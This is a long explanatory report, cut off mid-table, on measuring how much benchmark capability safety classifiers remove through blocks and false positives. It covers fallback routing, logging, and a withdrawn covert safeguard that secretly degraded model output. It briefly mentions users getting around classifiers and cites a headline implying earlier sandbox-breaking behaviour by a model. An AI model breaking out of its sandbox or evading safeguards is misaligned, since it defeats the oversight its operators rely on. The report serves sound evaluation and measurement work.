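# Estimating the capability lost to false positives of safety classifiers in AI evaluation runs

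## What a safety classifier does to a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, and usually report the result as a percentage. Many of the newest models run alongside safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that screen a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can stop an answer. Companies install these classifiers to keep a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The classifiers also block answers to some harmless test questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, so the score depends on both the model's ability and how much the classifier let through. Evaluators have several ways of estimating the classifier's effect on the score, all of them imperfect.

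Each problem in a benchmark is called an item. Some items are exam questions, such as the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond, which experts in the field answer correctly and most other people do not. Others are tasks, such as the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Software called the harness gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. Because a model may succeed at an item once and fail the next time, evaluators often allow several attempts, called trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report published with those models, averages each Terminal-Bench score over five trials per task, or 445 trials in all.

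### Blocks and refusals

A model can decline a request without any classifier, because companies train their models to turn down dangerous requests. This is a model refusal, and the model writes the text itself. A block happens when a classifier stops the model from answering or continuing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the two as separate defenses.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of whether models give away dangerous biomedical detail, sorts every request into three outcomes: a normal answer, a model-written refusal, or a block by the provider. Answers and refusals go through the same marking procedure, because a refusal is still text written by the model, and some refusals open with a disclaimer and then leak the information. A block leaves no answer to mark, so it is mostly evidence about the classifier rather than the model. *BioDisclose* labels blocked requests as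 no disclosure, on the grounds that this describes the deployed system, and does not try to infer what the model would have written.

Anthropic describes Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier as a two-stage system. A probe, a small detector that runs on the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic. Suspicious traffic goes to a second language model trained for the purpose, and the decision to block depends on both results. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form. Many current benchmarks also use such tasks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks also cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A stray file in a test environment could therefore trigger a block even when the question is harmless.

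Depending on the settings, a blocked request may end with no answer, or the system may pass it to another, usually weaker, model. Passing it on is called fallback. If the evaluator counts the second model's answers as the first model's, the result is a blended score.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for AI agents doing company work, ran into provider-side blocks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the problem is not limited to one company.

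### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Most of the published numbers come from one pair of models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights (a neural network's learned numbers) under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers). Another classifier covered a narrow range of work on building frontier language models. Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's apps, blocked Fable requests went automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, the programming interface that most evaluators use, blocked requests failed unless the developer had turned on fallback.

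Running the same weights with the classifiers on and off gives about as clean a comparison as possible, but outsiders could test only the Fable configuration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that independent testers had no way to evaluate Mythos 5. Even Anthropic's own summary of some twenty benchmarks gives scores for both configurations on only four.

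Later models have kept this arrangement. A US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both original models on June 12, and Fable returned to general use on July 1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again with identical weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the current pair as "the same underlying model". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. The Mythos version that customers get has looser safeguards but may still have some, so only the Mythos scores that Anthropic obtained with the safeguards off count as unfiltered.

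At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests, but put the share of sessions affected below 5%. The rates reported on benchmarks were much higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, and that another firm, Vals AI, reported blocks on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic itself recorded fallback in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench. These rates are not strictly comparable with the session rate, because a session is a different unit from a task. Higher rates on benchmarks are to be expected, though, because benchmark writers favor hard science and computing problems, and the classifiers monitor those areas. A block rate depends on both the classifier and the items it is applied to,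 so the rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the rate on a test.

### Delivered and underlying capability

Someone choosing a model to work with wants to know its delivered capability, which is how well the product performs as sold, with blocked answers counted. A filtered score, taken with the classifiers on, measures this. A risk assessor wants to know the underlying capability, because classifiers can fail. Users find prompts that get around them, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them. Anthropic discusses weight theft in relation to Mythos 5's biological abilities and thinks a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of success. It took all its reported cybersecurity scores from Mythos 5 with safeguards off, because those figures are the most relevant to its risk assessment. Elsewhere in the same document, it reports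 scores for Mythos or Fable depending on context, and labels which model it used.

Readers can misjudge a model if they mistake one number for the other. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reproduces two scores that Vals AI published for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second on Vals AI's list. Its score fell to 55.56%, and its rank to 94th, when every blocked question was counted as wrong. The lower score is not evidence that Fable knows less science than the model in 93rd place, because Anthropic's score for the same weights on the same questions, under the name Mythos 5, was 94.1%.

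The Batch article argues that testing Fable with the classifiers bypassed would not settle the matter, because the public cannot use that version. This objection seems right for a buyer but is irrelevant to a risk assessor. The article also points out, more convincingly, that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a delivered score holds only for its date. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

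### The loss on a set of items

The quantity that connects the two capabilities is the capability loss, the unfiltered score minus the filtered score on the same items. Take a benchmark of $n$ items. Let $u_i$ be the model's score on item $i$ with the classifiers off, and $f_i$ its score with them on, both between 0 and 1. The loss is the average difference:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-f_i)$$

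On an item that no classifier blocks, the model gives the answer it would have given anyway, so $f_i=u_i$ and the term vanishes. Only the set of blocked items, $B$, contributes. On each of those the filtered score is whatever the evaluator's scoring rule credits. Call it $c_i$: zero if a block counts as a failure, or the fallback model's mark if its answer counts. Writing $b$ for the block rate, the share of items in $B$, and bars for averages over $B$,

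$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in B}(u_i-c_i)=b\,(\bar u_B-\bar c_B)$$

The capability loss equals the block rate times the difference between the accuracy the model would have had on the blocked items and the score those items received. If the classifier blocks an item in only some trials, the same formula works with trials in place of items.

The derivation assumes that a classifier affects the score only by blocking. Anthropic says that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback, as the formula requires. But the first version of the safeguard against frontier model development altered the model's capabilities while it ran, and Anthropic replaced it with ordinary fallback within days of launch. A safeguard of that kind can lower a score even when the block rate is zero, and the formula would not count that loss. The derivation also ignores chance. Models do not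 answer identically every time, so two runs will differ somewhat even on items that no classifier touches, and the formula holds for expected scores but only approximately for observed ones.

Model refusals affect the score both with and without classifiers, so they cancel out and the loss measures only the classifiers' effect. Removing the model's own reluctance requires a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request.

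In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items with one trial each, a safety classifier blocks 20 items. Eight of these blocks are false positives (the items should have gone through) and 12 are correct.

| Group of items | Number | Right, classifiers off | Right, blocks count as wrong | Right, fallback answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 80 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Blocked, false positive | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
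| Blocked, correctly | 12 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 68 | 77 |

The unfiltered score is 80%. The model would have got 12 of the 20 blocked items right, so $\bar u_B$ is 0.60. If blocks count as wrong, the loss is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0) = 0.12, or 12 points, which matches the drop from 80% to 68%. The fallback model gets 9 of the 20 right, so if its answers count, the loss is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.03, or 3 points.

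If the same 20 blocks instead fall on items that the model would have failed anyway, $\bar u_B$ is zero, and so is the loss if blocks count as wrong. With fallback, the loss is negative, because the weaker model picks up 9 points that the tested model would have missed. The block rate is the same as before, so it gives only an upper bound on the loss. With scores between 0 and 1, a classifier that blocks 5% of items can lower the score by at most 5 percentage points, and it may not lower it at all.

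On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. The loss of 3.7 points is less than a fifth of the block rate. Dividing the loss by the block rate suggests that Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 finishing the affected trials, scored about 18 points lower on them than Mythos 5 would have. This estimate is rough because the standard error on the 3.7-point difference is about 2.3 points, treating the 445 trials in each run as independent, so the true loss could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The loss was also small largely because Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the benchmark by itself. It would have been larger if Anthropic had counted the blocked trials as failures.

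### The part due to false positives

Calling a block a false positive requires a standard for what the classifier should have allowed. Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 similarly refers to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". This definition is less clear in practice because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, and at first it blocked almost all biology queries. A block on a textbook genetics question in June was therefore both deliberate and, by Anthropic's definition, a false positive.

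False positives are harder to identify in ProgramBench. Its items give the model a compiled program and ask for source code that behaves the same way, which appears harmless. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score because the task falls within a category its cybersecurity classifiers block. Those blocks are correct if judged by the classifiers' scope, but mistaken if judged by whether the items are harmless. A false-positive count is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator names the standard used.

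Once the standard is fixed, the arithmetic is the same as before with a smaller set. Let $F$ be the wrongly blocked items and $b_F$ their share of the whole benchmark:

$$L_F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in F}(u_i-c_i)=b_F\,(\bar u_F-\bar c_F)$$

In the invented example, with blocks counted as wrong, false positives account for 7 of the 12 points lost and correct blocks for the other 5. With fallback, false positives account for 1 point and correct blocks for 2. Multiplying the total loss by the fraction of blocks that are false positives is not a reliable substitute for the item-level sum. With blocks counted as wrong, it gives 4.8 points (12 × 8/20) instead of 7, because the model does better on the wrongly blocked items (7 of 8) than on the correctly blocked ones (5 of 12). The shortcut works only where the average gap between unfiltered and credited scores is the same in both groups, and there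 is no general reason to expect that.

ExploitBench, an extreme case, measures how far a model gets toward exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, on a scale of 16 steps. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5, with safeguards off, completed 10.75 steps on average in the better of its two set-ups, and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Anthropic reasons that Fable 5, with fallback on, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so the loss is roughly five steps out of 16. By Anthropic's standard, almost none of that loss is due to false positives, because the classifier is meant to block exploit writing.

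Which loss to estimate depends on the purpose. For a risk assessment, an evaluator has to recover the underlying capability by adding all of $L$ back to the filtered score, including the loss from correct blocks. The false-positive part, $L_F$, is the capability that a more precise classifier could return to legitimate users.

An evaluator who kept good records of the run can get the identity's block rate and credited score from them, but not the accuracy the model would have had on the blocked items, because the classifier stopped the answers needed to measure it.

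## How blocks appear in the records of a run

Evaluators can only count the blocks that appear in their records. Blocks are easy to miss because a blocked request often looks like a successful call with an empty or very short answer, and the results table may omit the field that gives the reason.

### From request to logged result

A harness begins each step of a test by sending the model's API a request containing the standing instructions, the question and, on an agent task, everything the model has read and done so far. A classifier can stop the request before the model produces any output, or partway through the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation for the feature, *Refusals and fallback*, covers both cases and tells developers to discard any partial text. Some blocks arrive after the model has started writing, and the cybersecurity probe reads the model's internal activity, so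 *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* oversimplifies when it describes flagged prompts as never reaching Fable 5.

Every API response has a field named `stop_reason`, a code for why the text ended. After a block the code is "refusal", a word Anthropic's developer pages also use for classifier blocks. Another field, the category, gives the policy area, which can be "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (work on competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (attempts to make the model write out its private reasoning) or "general_harms" (everything else in the usage policy). The category is null if the block fits none of these areas. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so a harness that detects blocks by looking for a category will miss the blocks where it is null.

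A benchmark on any subject, even mathematics, could lose items to a safety classifier's reasoning category because of the answer format its prompts request. According to Anthropic, these blocks usually come from prompts that ask for a scratchpad section before the answer, or for a "reasoning" field in structured output. Test prompts often ask for this because showing the working tends to help the model and lets a grader follow how it reached the answer. Anthropic advises changing the prompt and recommends no fallback model for this category.

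After a block, the harness gets an empty or partial answer by default. If fallback is turned on, it gets another model's answer, and the response records the switch in three places. The model field names the model that answered, a marker in the text shows where one model took over from the other, and a list of attempts gives the number of tokens each model used.

The fallback answer may contain text from both models. If the harness streams the response (receives it piece by piece) and a classifier blocks it partway through, the second model continues from the text the first had written. Without streaming, the API drops that text and the second model starts over. Two evaluators with the same fallback setting can therefore get different answers to the same blocked question if only one of them uses streaming.

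After a fallback, the API also sends later steps of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. These steps carry no takeover marker, because no classifier stopped them. If a classifier blocks step 10 of a 50-step task and the routing holds, the fallback model answers 41 steps, but the record contains only one block. An evaluator who counts markers will therefore greatly underestimate how much of the work the fallback model did, and counting fallback answers instead would overestimate the number of blocks.

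Sticky routing might even let a block in one trial affect other trials of the same item. The API identifies a conversation by a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of its opening part, and all trials of an item normally start with the same prompt. If that is enough for a match, the API would send the other trials to the fallback model without trying the tested model first. Anthropic's description leaves open whether this happens, but if it did, the tested model would be missing from the list of attempts.

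Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, converts these signals to the stop reason "content_filter", as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains. By default, it treats a block like any other model output. Depending on the settings, an agent may retry the step; otherwise it stops, and the item goes on to scoring. The item typically scores zero, which the documentation calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

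An evaluator can instead set `fail_on_refusal`, which turns a block into an error that includes the model and the category. On its own, this setting stops the whole run at the first block, so the evaluator also needs a second option that records the failed item and continues the run. Some agent programs catch errors from their own model calls, which can hide the block again.

Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. Moving a test from one platform to another could therefore change a blended score to one that counts blocks as failures, even if the test itself stays the same. Heavy load can have the same effect on part of a run, because the API returns the original refusal when the fallback model is over its rate limit. Some blocked items then get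 the fallback model's answer, while others remain refusals.

The category of a block can also be missing from the record. UK AISI says that when a fallback model answers, the API does not return the reason the first model's attempt was stopped. Anthropic's documentation describes a takeover marker that includes the category, although it may be null. The two pages may describe different versions of the feature. Keeping the raw response is safer than relying on a harness's summary of it.

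### Uncounted blocks

Blocks go uncounted mainly because the API returns them with HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request. Software that monitors for failed requests therefore misses them. In batch mode, where the API processes many requests together, a blocked request gets the result type "succeeded".

PeerRank is a benchmark in which models answer questions and then mark one another's answers blind. According to *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), an article by Caura.ai, which runs the benchmark, the software logged all 110 of Fable 5's calls as OK in a July 2026 run. Staff became suspicious of the scores and sent some questions again, this time recording the stop reason. Four came back as refusals with no text. These questions were about the differences between DNA and RNA, the differences between mitosis and meiosis, how a cell divides, and how the gene-editing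 tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. Fable 5 answered the control questions, on the formula for water and the atomic number of carbon, as usual.

In its next run, with ten models and 200 questions, PeerRank did count the blanks and found six for Fable. It still included them in the averages, with the scores of around 1 out of 10 that the other models had given them. Fable finished third with a mean of 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 on 8.48. If all 200 questions count equally, removing six scores of 1 raises Fable's mean to about 8.58, enough for first place.

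Fable came first or second in three of the five subject categories but ninth of ten in factual knowledge, with 7.93, and its scores varied more than any other model's. If each category had 40 questions and all six blanks were factual ones, Fable averaged about 9.15 on the factual questions it answered, close to its two sibling models' 9.24 and 9.15. The blanks could therefore explain the whole dip. However, PeerRank had not confirmed that all six were biology refusals, and Fable may simply be weaker at factual knowledge. A pattern like this is a good reason to check the stop reasons, but it is not a substitute for them.

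When a block occurs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool and the harness for some evaluations, the evaluator still gets a full answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Anyone who read only the answers unknowingly got a score that combined results from both models.

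Blocks can also happen outside the main conversation. An agent may start subagents, which are further model calls for parts of the task, and Anthropic warns that the fallback setting does not carry over to calls made from inside a tool. A single turn can contain several blocks, and a harness that saves only the main agent's stop reason misses the rest. Graders can trigger classifiers too, since they read the same biology or security material. UK AISI lets evaluators set the refusal option separately for the grader, which is useful because a blocked grader leaves an answer unmarked even though the tested model completed the task.

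### A safeguard that left no trace

Fable 5's first safeguard for AI development work was worse for record-keeping than any of these, because it produced no stop signal and gave the user no notice. It applied to work such as building training infrastructure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the original passage from the system card before Anthropic replaced it.

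The passage listed three possible ways to weaken the model. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the company can switch on when needed. With any of these, the record shows a complete answer from Fable 5 with a normal ending.

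Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. That rate is negligible for most benchmarks, but the safeguard would have affected a benchmark of AI research tasks far more often, and the evaluator could not have known how often.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours of the launch. Anthropic apologized when it announced the change to ordinary fallback. In a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), it said that users would see every switch and that the API would give a reason.

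The statement also explained why the safeguard was originally invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. The change still helps measurement, because evaluators can correct for blocks they can see. The logs don't show how the invisible safeguard affected AI-development tasks run in the first days after launch, so evaluators have to run those tasks again.

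### Telling blocks from other failures

An empty or useless answer can have several causes, only some of them related to safety. A reader can usually identify the cause from the stop reason and the text together.

| What happened | Did the call succeed? | Stop reason | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier block, no fallback | Yes | "refusal" ("content_filter" in Inspect) | None, or a fragment |
| Classifier block, fallback answered | Yes | Usually a normal ending | Complete, under another model's name |
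| Model refusal | Yes | Usually a normal ending | A refusal in the model's words |
| Truncated answer | Yes | Output limit reached | Breaks off |
| Crash, overload or rate limit | No | None | None |

The evaluator can sort the records by elimination. The first step is to remove failed calls, which the harness can usually repeat. Anthropic's fallback does not respond to server errors or rate limits on the tested model, so these remain visible as errors. The evaluator then removes answers that hit the output limit, since these reflect the token budget more than safety. Of the rest, those with a refusal code are the likely blocks. A person or another model then has to read the remaining answers to find refusals that the tested model wrote itself.

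Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, separates API refusals from model refusals in this way. The firm tests proprietary models through their makers' own APIs, where classifiers may be active, but runs open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines without safety classifiers. An open-weight model's refusals in this index must therefore all be model refusals, while a proprietary model's total can include both kinds. Comparing the two totals would partly compare a company's filters with another model's training.

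The refusal code can indicate either a classifier block or the model's own refusal, according to a billing guide from Anthropic, and the category shows which classifier was responsible. The category was null in PeerRank's four cases, but other evidence points strongly to a classifier. The answers contained no words, whereas a model that declines normally writes something. The same four questions also failed again on a different day, while the chemistry and physics controls went through.

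Without stop reasons, evaluators have to infer the cause of a refusal from patterns in the answers. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this for 19 models in *RefusalBench* in May 2026, before Fable's release. They asked each model 141 protein-design questions, five times each, and had three other language models classify the responses. Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% got the same reason label, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the effect comes from the access path (the API and its filters) rather than the weights.

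The label is weak evidence, because "safety policy" would fit almost any refusal of a question about a pathogen, whether it came from a separate filter or the model itself. A smaller experiment in the same work is more persuasive. It tested four alternative wordings of the standing instructions on 36 of the questions. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models tested, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. A separate filter might well be less sensitive to such wording than a model's own refusals, but a firmly trained model could be equally stable. A logged stop reason would have been more direct evidence than either the label or the experiment.

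### Why long tasks lose more

Classifiers screen one request for a multiple-choice question but may screen hundreds for an agent task. *RefusalBench* points out that a refusal at any step in a chain of dependent steps ends the whole chain. So even if classifiers block a very small share of requests, they can block a large share of tasks.

Let $h$ be the probability that a classifier blocks a given step when it has blocked none before. The task survives that step with probability $1-h$. If $h$ is the same at every step, it survives all $n$ steps with probability $(1-h)^n$, and the probability of at least one block is

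$$P=1-(1-h)^n$$

With $h$ at 1% and 50 steps, this comes to 39.5%.

| Block probability per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

Solving the formula for the per-step block probability gives $h=1-(1-P)^{1/n}$. If a Terminal-Bench trial took 50 steps (an invented figure), a block probability of just under 0.5% per step would produce Fable 5's 20.9% fallback rate.

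A constant $h$ is a convenient simplification, but it causes errors that matter, partly because the chance of a block differs between tasks. Suppose that half the tasks in a benchmark have a 2% chance of a block at each step and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but over 50 steps the classifiers block only 31.8% of tasks, because all the blocks fall on the same half. For a given average $h$, differences between tasks always lower the share of tasks blocked, so using the average in the formula overstates the share lost.

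The risk of a block varies between steps within a task. Opening a particular file can raise the risk at that step and, because the file stays in the conversation, at every later step. If attempts were independent, one retry would cut a 1% chance of losing a step to 0.01%. But Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually gets another refusal, so the real benefit is much smaller. Retries can also inflate the count of refusals. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times by default, so a single step can put four refusals in the log.

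### LatchBio's test of Fable 5.1

The most detailed public evidence on blocks in long tasks comes from LatchBio, which makes software for biological data. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, LatchBio published results from 10,552 trajectories (complete records of a model working on a task) across its full set of benchmarks, from data analysis to drug development and biosecurity. It reported refusals on every long-horizon task and on nearly all the biosecurity and therapeutics tasks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

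On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which LatchBio attributes to a classifier screening the input. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, Fable 5.1 had written about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words), plus about 500 of private reasoning, and had run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for gene-activity measurements from single cells. LatchBio concludes that the model was looking at the raw data before the block.

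This timing does not fit a constant risk per step very well. In a 50-step task with a 1% risk at each step, half of the blocks would come after step 22. Unless LatchBio's tasks were very short, a median of four commands suggests that the risk is concentrated early, around when the data enters the conversation. If so, task length may matter less than the formula implies, and file contents may matter more. LatchBio infers the cause from timing and does not report stop reasons, so some of the refusals it counts could come from the model rather than a classifier.

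Refusals depended heavily on the subject of the task. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity. It also refused some less obviously risky work, including interpreting human genetic variants that affect drug response. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused requests for analysis methods. The tasks that got through were therefore not a random sample. LatchBio makes the same point about its comparison with Opus 5, which it could not quantify because so few tasks remained and they differed in difficulty.

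It did find individual tasks that Fable 5.1 got right and Opus 5 got wrong. In one, several tools had each produced a list of genetic deletions. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that appeared in at least two lists, while Opus 5 counted all of them and got far too many. Passing a blocked task to the weaker model can therefore lose a correct answer, even when that model completes the task.

### The effect of the harness

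LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, Claude Code and Pi, and saw more refusals in Pi on every benchmark. The gap was widest on SpatialBench-Verified, where the refusal rate was 49.3% in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The weights and tasks were the same, so an evaluator could have published either figure as Fable 5.1's block rate on this benchmark.

A difference in the number of steps alone is a possible explanation for this gap, but it seems unlikely. Under the constant-risk formula, Pi would have needed about 3.7 times as many steps as Claude Code, which is a lot for the same tasks. LatchBio had also seen the opposite pattern earlier with Opus 5, when Claude Code had more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

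The two harnesses also give the model different standing instructions and tool descriptions, and the classifiers may react to these. In *RefusalBench*, changing the instructions moved Anthropic's refusal rates by at most 6.7 points, while the gap here is 32.5 points. But that experiment used older models and questions that needed a single answer, so it does not rule out a larger effect on agents.

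The difference may also come partly from how tasks were counted. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically falls back to another model when a Fable model's classifiers flag a request. If this happened in LatchBio's runs and an Opus model finished the task, LatchBio might have counted the task as answered, and the Claude Code figure would be too low. LatchBio does not say how it treated such cases. Nothing it published distinguishes this explanation from a real difference in how often the classifiers fired, but a log of which model answered each step would.

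### What to record

The minimum useful record has one row for every model call, including calls by subagents and graders. Each row should identify the item, trial and step, because the block rate depends on which of these is counted. In a hypothetical run of ten items, with five trials per item and up to 50 steps per trial, classifiers might block five trials, each on a different item. The block rate would then be 50% of items, 10% of trials and about 0.2% of steps. The formula for the capability loss should use the rate in the same unit as the score. The step number also shows how much of the task the model had finished before the block.

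The row should also hold the stop reason, the category (even if null), the model requested and the model that answered. Because routing is sticky, the answering model must be saved at every step, not just where a switch occurs. Retries need their own numbers so that four refusals of one step do not count as four blocked steps.

For the run as a whole, the evaluator should save the name and version of the harness, its standing instructions, the platform, and the settings for fallback, streaming and retries. LatchBio's figures show how much can depend on the harness. The evaluator should also record the date, because companies retune their classifiers and may not change the model's name when they do.

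The full text of every blocked request is worth keeping, including the files and tool results the model had read by then. A reviewer needs the same input the classifier had to judge later whether the block was a false positive, because the category gives only a broad policy area.

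## Deciding which blocks are false positives

A reviewer with the full text of a blocked request can judge the block by either of two standards. Under the policy standard, a block is a false positive if the developer did not mean the classifier to cover the request. Under the harm standard, it is a false positive if answering would have done no harm. Developers need the policy standard to measure how well their classifier follows their policy, and users need the harm standard to measure how much capability they lose to the policy and the classifier together. The two standards often agree, but on some benchmarks false positives explain all of the capability loss under one standard and none of it under the other.

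### Reading the developer's policy

The policy standard requires a written policy, such as the one Anthropic published for its cybersecurity classifiers after Fable 5 returned to general use. That policy sorts requests into four tiers, two of which cover "dual use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Tier | Examples | Anthropic's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block everything |
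| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, password attacks | Block until it has better controls on who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models already find | Allow many requests, though it still blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, malware reverse engineering, education | Allow |

By this standard, a block in the top two tiers is correct and a block in the benign tier is a false positive. Blocks in the low-risk tier are harder to classify because the tier overlaps with the safety margin, where blocks are deliberate. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 too. Counting blocks in the margin as false positives seems right, since Anthropic calls them that. An evaluator can also label them separately and report the false-positive loss with and without them.

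Policy labels can go out of date. Anthropic treats finding a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models could easily find it and as high-risk otherwise, so an item can change tier when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic also changes the rules. It lets all Fable 5.1 users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs (the machine-readable files that computers run). A block on a very hard source-code item could therefore be correct for Fable 5 and a false positive for Fable 5.1.

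The published policy may also describe a narrower classifier than the one in use. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the cases Fable refused most often in RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, were standard presentations of inherited metabolic disorders. The questions it refused in MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, covered ordinary anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. But the example Anthropic's documentation gave of what its biology classifier targets was predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The study left open whether the classifier was acting far outside its stated scope or an undocumented safeguard was responsible. The first explanation is much more likely, because Anthropic chose a very broad biology block for the launch.

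### ProgramBench under each standard

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the standards can diverge. It uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the FFmpeg video software and the SQLite database. The model has to rebuild each program from a compiled copy and its documentation, without internet access. File permissions let it run the compiled program but not read the file, so the model cannot decompile it (turn it back into source code). It has to work out whatever the documentation leaves out by trying inputs and watching the outputs.

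Blocking these tasks is a mistake by the harm standard, because anyone can download the original source code, so a rebuilt copy gives an attacker nothing new, and the task doesn't require finding a security flaw. The blocks are correct by the policy standard, since Anthropic meant its cyber classifiers to cover this kind of task. One reasonable argument for such a rule is that attackers often have only the compiled program while defenders usually have the source, which is why Anthropic still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs. A classifier that receives only the conversation may also be unable to confirm that the source code is public. Still, the rule is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later list, which counts taking malware apart as benign.

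*Claude's Benchmark Problems* includes a chart showing a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench. If Opus 4.8 did all the work on every task, the blended score would be Opus 4.8's own. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many episodes of work it was allowed, and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%, so the loss would be about 5 points. The whole loss would be due to false positives under the harm standard, but none of it would be under the policy standard.

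It is less clear whether the blocks on Fable 5.1 were false positives. When Anthropic ran it on ProgramBench in teams of agents, a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes, but under 1% of all turns. A classifier that treated the whole task as forbidden would probably have fired much more often. The blocks seem more likely to have been triggered by particular moments in the work, and if so, many may be false positives even under the policy standard.

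### Labeling by subject

The easiest way to label blocks is by the subject of the question. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent probe, tested Fable 5 on 120 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It used 15 questions from each of eight subjects and grouped the subjects by how close they were to the classifiers' targets.

| Group | Blocked, out of 15 per subject | Total |
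|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | High-school mathematics 0, philosophy 0, econometrics 0 | 0 of 45 |
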